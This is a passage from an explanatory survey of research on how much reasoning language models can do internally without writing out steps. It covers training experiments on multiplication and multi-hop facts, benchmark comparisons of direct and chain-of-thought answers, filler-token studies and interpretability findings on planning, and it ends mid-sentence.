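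The gains were smaller on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. After training that gradually removed the written steps, Mistral 7B solved 51% of the problems, compared with 38% after training on answers only and 68% when it wrote its steps. The 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 solved 31%, 28% and 74% respectively, so it lost most of the gain from written steps when they were removed. The working in these problems was only about 20 tokens long, so the number of steps does not explain why it was harder to internalize than nine-digit multiplication. One likely reason is that word problems need different operations in different orders, whereas multiplication always follows the same procedure.

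#### Why answers alone do not teach multiplication

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compared two-layer transformers trained from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers. A model trained with written steps that were gradually removed got every test problem right. A model trained on answers only got about 81% of individual digits right but at most about 1% of whole products, and a 12-layer model trained the same way did no better.

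Each digit of a product depends on a sum of single-digit products plus any carry. For 12 × 34, the last digit comes from 2 × 4 = 8. The tens are 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives a 0 and a carry of 1, and the hundreds are 1 × 3 plus the carry, which makes 4. The result is 408. With four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten such products, six of them through the carry.

The model trained only on answers learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one almost immediately, and the third from the right later. It never learned the four digits in between, which Newman's example suggested would be hardest. Training continued to optimize those four digits, the only remaining source of loss, but the model did not improve.

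In the successful model, the first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text. The second layer then collected the results needed for each digit of the answer. Bai and colleagues used this finding to train another two-layer model without any written working. They trained it to predict the answer and to represent the correct running sum internally at each digit, such as 4 for the hundreds in 12 × 34. This model reached 99% accuracy. Two layers were therefore enough, and ordinary training failed because the answers gave the network too little guidance towards the intermediate sums.

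Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of learning connections between distant digits. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication doesn't inherently have such connections. In the method that schools teach, each step uses only two digits and a carry, so the distance comes from how the problem is laid out. On either account, larger models of the same kind would not necessarily fix the failure.

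More varied training data can help. Deng and colleagues describe MathGLM, a two-billion-parameter model that trained on both short and long calculations and answered without writing out steps. It got 95% of four-digit and 90% of five-digit products right. They also cite work by Shen and colleagues in which GPT-2 Small learned products of up to 14 digits from a mixture of easier and harder problems. Easy examples can help a network learn parts of a calculation that it doesn't learn from the hardest ones, as with path-star graphs that have shorter arms.

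### Combining facts

Some hidden work means combining facts stored in a model's weights. For example, a model may have learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. To complete "Barack's wife was born in", it must retrieve Michelle and then her year of birth. These two steps are called hops.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts about 2,000 entities. The training text included all the single facts and some of the two-hop combinations. After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned over 99% of the training text, but it completed at most 9.2% of new combinations correctly. When they continued training for about 50 times as long on the same text, accuracy on new combinations rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

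Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much each method has to store. The training text in this experiment contained about 40,000 single facts and roughly 270,000 combinations. Memorizing everything takes more than 300,000 entries. A network that looks up one fact in its lower layers and another in its upper layers needs at most two copies of each single fact, or about 80,000 entries. The network learns the memorizing method first, but weight decay, a standard penalty on large connection strengths, gradually favours the more compact one.

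The speed of this change depended on the ratio of combinations to single facts, and hardly at all on the total amount of text. With 18 combinations per fact, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7% before the model had finished learning the training text. A model may therefore be more likely to learn to make an inference internally from a corpus that often states the conclusions of that inference than from one that mostly states separate facts.

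One failure remained even after two million training steps. The network still scored 0% on combinations of facts that appeared in the training text only on their own. Nothing in training pushed the network to store a second copy of these facts in its upper layers, where it performs the second lookup. Writing the intermediate name should avoid this problem, because the next pass can then look up the second fact from the first layer onwards.

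*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), a study of transformers that reuse the same layers, also suggests that the ability gained through grokking may not extend to new facts. It finds that models follow the same path when combining familiar facts before and after grokking, and that successful grokking does not guarantee that a model reasons through the intermediate fact.

#### The price of another hop

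The amount of training text needed rises steeply with each added hop. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The larger of their two invented worlds had 500 people and 20 kinds of relation. The training text contained every individual fact, and the model had to answer new questions directly. They counted a model as successful if it got more than 80% right.

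| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions that were enough | With easier questions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | No test |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

The last column counts only questions with the full number of hops. Yao and colleagues tried a limited set of training sizes, so the true thresholds lie below these figures. Three points are limited evidence of exponential growth, but the increase is large. With half of the four-hop training questions, accuracy was only 6.3%.

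The model needed many training examples mostly because it had to learn so many combinations of relations. When the first two relations were always the same, it learned four-hop questions from just 20,000 examples, although each answer still took four lookups. Inside the trained network, successive layers retrieved successive people in the chain, so the network had enough layers to do the lookups without writing them out.

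The model needed fewer training examples when easier questions came first. It began with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, so that each stage could build on lookups the model had already learned. Mixing easy and hard questions from the start helped much less, and the four-hop task still needed two million examples. Developers usually shuffle much of their training text, which is closer to mixing than to a planned order. The benefit of mixing lengths on small path-star graphs may therefore not carry over to long inferences in a real corpus.

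### When most texts omit the working

In a real corpus, a few authors may show every step of a calculation while most leave the steps out. Tsilivis and colleagues used their parity texts as a simplified version of this. They varied the share of texts with steps to see what a model learns from the mixture.

When a quarter of the training texts showed the steps for computing parity, the model wrote steps in about a quarter of its own answers, and those answers were right. In the rest, it answered immediately and was right half the time. Learning to compute parity in writing did not teach it to compute parity internally, so on texts without steps it kept giving the two possible answers equal probability, for a loss of 0.69 nats per text.

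Users often have a model choose the most probable token at each point instead of sampling. In that case the ability can disappear from view. Suppose a share p of the texts shows the steps. These texts begin with the parity of the first bit, which is just the bit itself. Half of the short answers happen to begin with the same symbol. After writing that symbol, the model has to choose between continuing and stopping:

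probability of continuing = 2p / (1 + p)
probability of stopping = (1 − p) / (1 + p)

Continuing is more probable than stopping only if p is greater than one third. If p is one quarter, the model has a 40% probability of continuing and a 60% probability of stopping, so when it picks the more probable option it always stops after the first symbol and is right half the time. Tsilivis and colleagues proved this threshold for a simplified model and observed almost the same one in transformers. Testing only the most probable answer would suggest that the model had learned nothing about parity.

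Reinforcement learning then revealed the ability very quickly. The model wrote many answers, and training strengthened the correct ones. All the answers with steps were correct but only half of the short ones were, so each round doubles the odds of writing steps. If a quarter of the answers have steps at the start, one round raises the share to 40%, which is above the threshold. Starting from 1%, it takes six rounds to pass the threshold. In the experiments with 50 bits, accuracy rose from chance to 100% after relatively few examples, and the answers grew from one symbol to 50. The model became accurate by writing more steps and showed no sign of having learned to do the work in one pass.

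Five-digit multiplication followed the same pattern. When 10% or 25% of the training examples included the intermediate steps, GPT-2 models trained from scratch got almost nothing right if they always chose the most probable token. After reinforcement learning, they approached 100%. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K with steps in only 5% of the solutions. After ordinary training, it did worse than a model that had seen steps in every solution. Reinforcement learning soon raised it to that model's level and then higher, probably by drawing on what Llama had learned before the experiment.

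The mixture is simpler than a real corpus. Its long texts are complete and correct, and they solve exactly the same problems as the short ones. A real corpus may contain very few examples of some kinds of hidden work, such as the failed attempts behind a proof. The result might then resemble the hardest multiplication setting, which used seven-digit numbers and included working in 10% of the examples. In that setting, the model did not learn to write the steps correctly in any of three runs, and reinforcement learning had no successful solutions to strengthen.

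## Tests of trained models that must answer directly

Researchers can also test how much existing large language models work out before writing anything. They usually ask a model the same question twice, once telling it to reason step by step and once telling it to give only the answer. For example, the question might be "A baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls and sells 50. How many are left?" In a chain of thought, the model can write 6 × 12 = 72 and read the 72 back before subtracting. To answer directly, it has to produce 22 without first writing 72.

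The comparison fails if the direct answer includes written working. Some models ignore the instruction and write out their steps anyway, and reasoning models may write a long chain that the user never sees. A long answer can itself serve as working, since a model that writes a forty-line function can use each line to work out the next. To check for working before the answer, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, recorded where in each response the answer began. With the direct prompt, it began within the first 70 characters on average, often right after the word "Answer:". With a chain, it usually began several hundred characters in, and sometimes more than 2,000.

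Kurtulush instead capped the length of direct answers, at 32 tokens for most tests. The cap excludes long chains, but the calculation about the rolls would fit, so only the instruction prevents short ones.

A test can also underestimate a model. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, had models track four letters through a series of swaps between four boxes. There are 24 possible arrangements, so guessing is right 4.2% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0% on direct answers after two swaps and 0.2% on longer lists. A score so far below chance suggests that the model failed to give a valid answer in the required form, so it is weak evidence of what the model could track. If nothing leaks, a direct score is therefore a lower limit on what the network can do internally.

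### Where written steps help

Sprague and colleagues first reviewed all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chains of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. Chains of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic problems, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, accuracy averaged 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

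They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. The table gives average accuracy across the models.

| Kind of question | Direct answer | With a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% |
| Symbolic problems | 45.2% | 56.1% |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| Reasoning in ordinary language | 58.3% | 60.3% |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% |

The mathematics row understates the gain on calculation because it includes GPQA, a set of hard science questions on which every model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, with or without a chain of thought. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o's score rose from 35.2% to 73.3% with a chain of thought.

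The same division appears within MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Sprague and colleagues separated out the questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's response. These were about a tenth of the total but accounted for more than half of the gain from chains of thought in 11 of the 14 models. The paper's figure of "as much as 95%" of the gain is close to the value for Llama 3.1 70B, which gained only 1.9 points in all. For Llama 2 7B, questions with an equals sign accounted for 10% of the gain. The pattern was more consistent on MMLU Pro, a harder version with more calculation. GPT-4o gained 17.7 points on it, nearly all on questions with an equals sign.

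When a chain of thought doesn't improve a model's answers, the model may have done the reasoning internally, or the question may not have required any. Most knowledge questions probably don't. A model that has stored the capital of Mongolia can recall it without deliberating, as can a person who knows it. So high scores on such questions without a chain of thought are weak evidence that training has compressed people's deliberation into a single forward pass.

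Another of their experiments separates planning a calculation from carrying it out. Models first wrote a Python program to solve a GSM8K word problem. They then either stated its result immediately, worked through it in writing, or passed it to a Python interpreter. Llama 3.1 70B solved 39.1% of the problems when it answered directly and 42.2% when it wrote the program first and then stated the result immediately. Working through the program in writing raised this to 94.7%, about the same as running it in the interpreter (94.4%). The model could write out the right operations in order, but most of the time it failed to carry them out without writing the steps. The experiment doesn't show that the planning would fit into one pass, because the model wrote the plan down too.

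### Accuracy by number of steps

Kurtulush tested three open models on up to 800 questions from each of five benchmarks. The table gives the results for the two Qwen-2.5 models. ARC-Challenge has school science questions, and HumanEval has short programming tasks.

| Benchmark | 7B, direct | 7B, with a chain | 32B, direct | 32B, with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1% | 91.1% | 39.9% | 93.8% |
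| MATH | 16.8% | 84.3% | 31.9% | 87.3% |
| MMLU | 74.1% | 78.7% | 82.0% | 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 95.2% |
| HumanEval | 74.4% | 45.7% | 62.2% | 85.4% |

The third model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 13.8% to 73.6% on GSM8K and gained 3.3 points on ARC-Challenge.

Sorting the GSM8K problems by the number of calculations in their solutions gives a more informative result. These are the figures for the 32B model.

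| Calculations | Problems | Direct answer | With a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

Direct accuracy is the same for problems with one, two or three calculations, then drops by two thirds for problems with more. With a chain of thought, accuracy hardly changes. On MATH, where Kurtulush used the number of equations as a rough measure of length, the 32B model's direct accuracy fell more gradually, from 45.5% to 15.4%, as the number of equations rose.

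Kurtulush attributes the decline to limited serial depth. But a 64-layer network probably has enough layers for half a dozen operations on small numbers. The formal bound that inspired the study also applies only to impossibly long prompts. The network may instead have failed to learn these calculations from answers alone, as happened in the multiplication experiments.

Kurtulush worked alone and registered the hypotheses and analyses publicly on 9 May 2026, after seeing the 7B model's accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU. The results contradicted one registered prediction, that chains would lower accuracy on tasks needing little serial work. The study also assigned each benchmark a type of computation, such as "sparse parity" for ARC-Challenge. Another language model classified the questions one by one and gave that label to only 1.5% of the ARC-Challenge questions. Agreement over all five benchmarks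 was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the registered target of 0.7. The labels are of little use, but the counts of calculations in GSM8K don't depend on them.

Models that already answer more than 90% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly when answering directly can't gain much from a chain of thought, and Kurtulush warns that the models may have seen these questions during training.

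### How direct answers improve with size

Larger models give better direct answers to mathematics problems. The table's figures for the first two model families come from Sprague and colleagues, and those for the third come from Kurtulush.

| Family | Sizes | GSM8K, direct | MATH, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B and 70B | 18.5% and 37.0% | 13.8% and 22.8% |
| Qwen 2 | 7B and 72B | 20.7% and 40.1% | 13.3% and 23.8% |
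| Qwen 2.5 | 7B and 32B | 23.1% and 39.9% | 16.8% and 31.9% |

In the first two families, a model with about nine or ten times as many parameters solved twice as many GSM8K problems directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best direct score, 62.2%, among the 14 models Sprague and colleagues tested. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the strongest current systems may do considerably better.

Part of the improvement may come from remembered answers. Kurtulush repeated the test on GSM-Symbolic, which keeps the structure of GSM8K problems but changes the names and numbers. Direct accuracy fell from 39.9% to 30.4% for the 32B model and from 23.1% to 19.2% for the 7B model. Kurtulush treats these drops as small because the gain from a chain stayed about as large as before, which does show that memorization can't explain that gain. But the drops matter more for what a pass can compute, since the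 larger model lost about a quarter of its direct score and its lead over the smaller one shrank from 16.8 points to 11.2.

Larger numbers also lower scores, both with and without a chain of thought. On GSM8K-Hard, which puts larger numbers into GSM8K problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's direct score was 32.3%, down from 62.2% on GSM8K. With a chain of thought, its score fell from 96.1% to 50.8%.

Xin's box task generates new problems so that models can't rely on remembered answers. When Qwen3 models answered directly, their accuracy on problems with two swaps rose from 9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 58% at 14 billion. No model in the study did noticeably better than chance on problems with 4 to 24 swaps. When it wrote out its steps, the 14B model was right 99.7% of the time even with 24 swaps.

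Increasing model size therefore improved accuracy on two swaps but produced no measurable ability on four, although a network can in principle merge four swaps in two rounds. The larger Qwen model solved some longer problems on GSM8K, but that benchmark is easier because its answers are often small round numbers and several calculations in a problem may not depend on one another.

### Questions that join two facts

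Researchers have also asked large trained models two-hop questions, such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" A correct direct answer doesn't prove that the model looked up the singer and then his mother. If the song and the mother's name appear together often enough in the training text, the model can link them without retrieving the singer.

An early study of the LLaMA-2 models, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), looked for signs of both lookups inside the network. In one version of the test, both signs appeared in at most 38% of cases for the 7B model and 43% for the 70B model, compared with 25% by chance. In another version, model size made no difference.

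*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) controlled for such associations. The two best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, succeeded on only 8.4% and 7.6% of the questions. Larger models consistently did slightly better than smaller ones from the same family. Success also varied with the kind of intermediate entity, so the overall percentage depends heavily on the mix of questions.

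Invented facts rule out shortcuts more completely. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on statements such as "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python". When asked who created Kevin's favorite programming language, the models often answered correctly without writing "Python" first. No earlier text could have linked this Kevin to the language's creator, so the models must have combined the two facts. Models also succeeded when both facts appeared together in a training text or in the prompt. The study leaves open how this ability changes with model size.

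The low success rate on questions without shortcuts may result from where a network stores its facts. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) measured how many facts transformers of different sizes could learn. The transformers seemed to need to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but only once to answer them with a chain of thought. This fits the grokking experiments, in which the network needed a second copy of a fact in its upper layers. However, Johnston and colleagues used probes to search the networks for the second copy and found no evidence of it.

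Two-hop questions can also be much easier than these results suggest. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) asked large open models questions such as what the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana is. Answering directly, DeepSeek V3 got 61% right and Kimi K2 got 69%. State capitals are common facts, but few texts are likely to give the last letter of a capital's name, so memorized answers probably explain little of this accuracy.

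The same researchers tested a longer chain of dependent steps with small systems of equations. For example, given the variables ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, the model must find 3da − 79. It has to double 51 to get 102, subtract 21 to get 81, triple that to get 243, and subtract 79 to get 164. DeepSeek V3 directly answered 31% of such problems correctly, and Kimi K2 18%. Models of this size can therefore sometimes carry out four dependent operations when answering directly, but they usually fail.

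### Dots in place of steps

Written steps give a model extra forward passes as well as intermediate results. To separate the two effects, experimenters can replace the steps with filler tokens, such as a row of dots. The dots contain no intermediate results, but the model still runs a forward pass at each one, and later positions can use what it computed there.

Unlike written steps, filler tokens can't add serial depth. A dot brings no intermediate result back to the first layer, so work done at its position can continue only in higher layers. Filler adds only breadth, by letting the model compute at more positions in parallel. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) points out that transformers remain within the complexity class TC0 even with a polynomial number of filler tokens.

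Pfau and colleagues built a task that needs this breadth. The model gets a list of numbers and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For example, 27, 41 and 42 qualify because their first digits add up to 10, and so do their second digits. A network can solve the task by assigning a pair of numbers to each dot, adding all the pairs at once, and then checking each sum against the remaining numbers. A list of 12 numbers has 66 pairs. A four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters learned to answer perfectly with dots, but failed without them even after five times as many training steps.

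The dots helped only after special training. Pfau and colleagues trained models on a mix of examples with dots and examples with the sums of the pairs written out. No sum depended on another. When the written examples used a more natural method, in which each step depended on earlier results, the models did not learn to use the dots. Most working that people write down also has steps that depend on earlier results. Earlier tests of Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on common benchmarks had also found no benefit from filler.

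More recent large models do benefit from filler text without special training. Brauer and colleagues placed dots, counting numbers or the alphabet between the question and the answer. The table gives the models' accuracy when answering directly, without and with this filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two remembered numbers | 21.1% and 24.1% | 27.3% and 35.6% |
| Last letter of an unnamed word | 61% and 70% | 69% and 75% |
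| System of equations | 31.1% and 61.0% | 18.4% and 36.4% |

An example of the first task is adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Brauer and colleagues tried several kinds and lengths of filler and highlighted these gains, so the smaller ones may be slightly overstated. On the equations, though, every length they tried significantly helped DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Scrambled sequences of numbers or letters helped less than ordered ones, and filler placed before the question did not help. The effect isn't universal among large models. Qwen 3 480B improved from 43% to 47% on the letter questions and did not improve at addition.

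Dots add no serial depth, so DeepSeek V3 must have had enough layers to solve at least the 61% of equations it solved with them. It solved half as many when it answered directly without dots. A model can therefore fail to answer directly because it has too few positions to compute in, even if it has enough layers.

The easy tokens in a proof might serve the same purpose by giving a network positions where it can prepare for harder ones. But these experiments used short questions with meaningless filler and did not test whether this happens in proofs that people wrote. Predicting real words also uses some of the network's capacity that dots would leave free.

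### When a chain lowers accuracy

Chains of thought sometimes make answers worse. The questions in the MuSiQue dataset require combining several facts. In Sprague and colleagues' tests, Qwen 2 72B got 69.0% of them right when it answered directly and 56.3% when it used a chain of thought. Across all 14 models, chains of thought made no overall difference on that dataset.

Some of the apparent harm from chain-of-thought reasoning comes from scoring. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 74.9% when it answered directly to 68.5% when it wrote a chain of thought first. The scoring program could not find an answer in 8.6% of the chain-of-thought responses, compared with 1.1% of the direct ones, and this difference is enough to account for the whole drop.

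In other cases, the effect of a chain of thought depends on the prompt. Phi-3 Small, a model from Microsoft, was asked to assign people to teams based on a short story. With only an instruction, a chain of thought lowered its accuracy from 61.6% to 47.2%. When the prompt included a worked example, a chain of thought raised it from 46.4% to 66.0%. Because the effect reversed when the prompt changed, these results are weak evidence about whether the task needs written steps.

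The largest drop in Kurtulush's study was on HumanEval, where the 7B Qwen model fell from 74.4% to 45.7% while the 32B model gained 23.2 points. Kurtulush does not explain this. The direct condition allowed up to 256 tokens of code, so the models could build their answers over many passes in both conditions. The comparison is therefore between writing code immediately and explaining it first. The smaller model also beat the larger one by 12 points when both answered directly, which is odd. Differences in how the models formatted their code may have affected the scores.

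A model that writes out a chain of steps tends to build on its own mistakes. Xin replaced one step in a model's working with a wrong but possible arrangement of the boxes and let the model continue. The 14B Qwen3 models gave the final answer that followed from the wrong arrangement at least 97% of the time. No model in the study returned to the correct arrangement in more than 6% of cases. Xin had switched off the long reasoning mode, in which such models may check their work, so these figures describe plain step-by-step answers. When a network can answer a question directly, writing out a chain adds opportunities for error.

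### What training produced the skill

These tests measure what a finished model can do, so a high score on direct answers doesn't show that predicting human text produced the ability. Most of the models had further training after learning to predict text. At that stage, developers typically train models on questions with answers and reward correct solutions, which could also improve direct answers.

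Xin's comparison addresses this because it includes Qwen3 models from before and after that further training. The earlier 14B version tracked two swaps correctly in 51% of cases and the later one in 58%, so most of the skill was present before the further training. But the first stage of Qwen3's training included, besides human writing, a large amount of text generated by earlier models, including textbooks and question-and-answer material.

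Xin tested copies of the open model OLMo 2 that its developers released from different points in training. The 7B version directly solved 3.0% of the two-swap problems after 1.9 trillion tokens and 5.3% after 2.9 trillion, both close to chance. The final version, after about 4 trillion tokens and a closing stage on selected data, reached 21.7%. Xin's measurements can't show whether the improvement came from the extra trillion tokens or from the selected data. They do show that a 7B model can be trained on nearly three trillion tokens without learning to combine two swaps reliably in the form this test requires.

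Even if models did learn to answer directly by predicting human text, they may have learned it from text that nobody wrote slowly. Answer keys, quiz answers, multiplication tables and invoice totals give results without any working, so predicting them is practice at answering directly. A person needs a minute or two for a typical GSM8K problem and a few seconds to track two swaps, whereas Yudkowsky's argument was about text that took hours. A model that has learned to do a minute of arithmetic directly may still be unable to find a construction that took its author an afternoon.

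A low direct score is equally hard to trace to training. Kurtulush's 32B model failed on most problems with four or more calculations, even though computing those answers would have lowered its training loss on texts that gave the result without the steps. The training data may have included too few of those texts, or partial progress toward an answer may not have lowered the loss, as with parity and the middle digits of a product. To find the cause, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on texts that differ only in how much working they show, and test the models on new problems.

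## Interpretability: what happens inside the pass

A correct direct answer may come from working through the steps, from memory or from a shortcut. Interpretability researchers try to tell these apart by examining the numbers a network computes during a forward pass. They look for numbers that seem to represent an intermediate result, then change them and check whether the output changes to match. This check matters more than finding the numbers, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use.

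### The state that contains Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. A single neuron in such a model usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a substitute for the neurons, built from 30 million "features". Each feature is inactive most of the time and often responds to one recognizable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features activated which others, removed the minor features and grouped the rest by meaning. The graph describes the substitute, so they tested it by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the original model.

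In one example, the researchers prompted Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". There was also a shortcut to the answer alongside this two-step route. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". Some replacements that were not US states had to be activated more strongly to change the answer.

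The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they published successful cases. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The Dallas example therefore shows that a pass can perform two-step recall, but not how often it does.

A later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), provides a success rate. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's internal state is inclined to make it say, now or later. To build it, the researchers measured how small changes to the state at one layer affect the state after the last layer, and averaged this over a thousand text samples:

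J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the state at layer ℓ, and h(final) is the last layer's state at the same position or a later one. Multiplying a state by J(ℓ) and converting the result into word scores gives the list.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" component of the state with the "ant" component changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers repeated this on 50 two-step prompts with randomly chosen replacements. The answer matching the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

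The component for "ant" might already contain some of the answer "6". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. The animal swap had to be made in earlier layers than the answer swap to take effect, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it. Some swaps may have failed because the model took a shortcut on those prompts, or because the lens captured only part of how it represents the animal. The basic lens covers only concepts that fit in one token. Anthropic's researchers were also studying their own models, though *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, applies the method to a small example on an open model.

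### Second hops that come too late

The second lookup can't begin until the first has produced a result, and by then the pass may have gone beyond the layers that store the second fact. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this problem in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They asked the models for facts such as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", and filtered out questions that a model could answer without the song title or without the word "performer".

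To find where a model had identified John Lennon, researchers copied its internal state at the word "Imagine" into a different prompt, which listed names with short descriptions. They concluded that the state represented Lennon if the model then named him. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, on questions it answered correctly, they first detected the performer around layer 8 on average and the performer's spouse around layer 17. They detected the performer in only 49% of these cases and the spouse in 71%, so the averages leave out many questions.

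Models sometimes got a question wrong although they knew both facts separately. In LLaMA 3 8B, the performer appeared around layer 12 on these questions, compared with layer 9 on the ones it got right. In two of the six models, however, the performer appeared slightly earlier on the questions they got wrong.

The strongest evidence comes from an intervention that Biran and colleagues call back-patching. They reran failed questions, but replaced the state at an early layer with the state from a later layer of the first run. The model could then use its early layers again, with the performer already identified. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

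These percentages count a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked. An 80-layer model has over 3,000 such pairs, so some corrections may be luck. The researchers also note that back-patching isn't yet a practical way to answer questions. Still, the result suggests that many failures happened because the needed fact was stored too early in the network, which fits the grokking experiments. Writing "John Lennon" in a chain of thought would avoid the problem without any search over layers.

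### Arithmetic by parallel routes

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku used two routes at the same time to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the final digits, 6 and 9, to look up the sum's last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

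This is relevant to Christiano's question of whether models think by following the steps that people write. Haiku had learned to reproduce the human explanation, but it had also learned a different way to get the answer.

The same features were active in ordinary text. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the publication year, 1995. It added the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, using the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Whoever wrote the citation presumably knew the year or looked it up, while the model had to calculate it. This is a small, successful case of what Yudkowsky described, in which predicting a text takes work that writing it did not, though the work here is a single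 addition that a person could do in seconds.

The 2026 study followed a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, in Opus 4.5. The intermediate results, 21 and 42, and the answer, 49, did not appear in the lens's lists in roughly the first third of the layers. They then rose together until about 71% of the way through the network, where they began to separate in the order of the calculation. 21 reached the top of the list first, followed by 42 about 8% of the network's depth later and 49 in the final layers. Further interventions confirmed that the model used these results at those depths.

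If this timing were typical, a pass would have little room for a fourth or fifth dependent operation, which would help explain why direct answers get worse on problems with more calculations. But this is one prompt, and the lens nearly always shows the next word in the final layers, so the late appearance of 49 may be weak evidence of when the model computed it. The lens is also less reliable for numbers than for some other concepts. In one test, 76 of 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and number words produced the matching answer. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

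### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise and choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

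The researchers then tested whether these features affected the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the middle of the line to lead to "habit". When they suppressed both words and strengthened a feature for "green", the final word changed only if they did this at the line break. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

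They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or the 30 million features may not include one for the word it planned. The 2026 study also found planning in Sonnet 4.5, using a different method. The model planned to end a line with "fight" and wrote "coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned word with "light", it wrote "morning light".

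This kind of planning lets a model prepare a rhyme before writing the line, as a poet may do. That weakens the argument that a model can't predict verse well because it works from left to right. But to predict a human poem, the model also has to guess which rhyme the poet chose. Having both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break is a way to prepare for either word. The plan also covers only one line of seven or eight words, whereas a proof may depend on a decision made two pages earlier.

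### Preparing for later tokens

The rhyme features mostly affect passes after the one that produced them. If this is common, a model could spread the computation for a hard token over many earlier passes. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two ways this could happen. In "pre-caching", the model computes something because it will help later, even though it doesn't help with the present token. With "breadcrumbs", the computation that best predicts the present token also happens to be useful later.

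Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models to measure pre-caching. A myopic model can still read what it computed at earlier positions, but unlike ordinary training, its training never adjusts those computations to help predict later tokens. The difference in loss between an ordinary model and a myopic one therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

They first built an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a switch. If the switch is off, it only has to repeat x. If the switch is on, it has to give a sum over the previous ten numbers:

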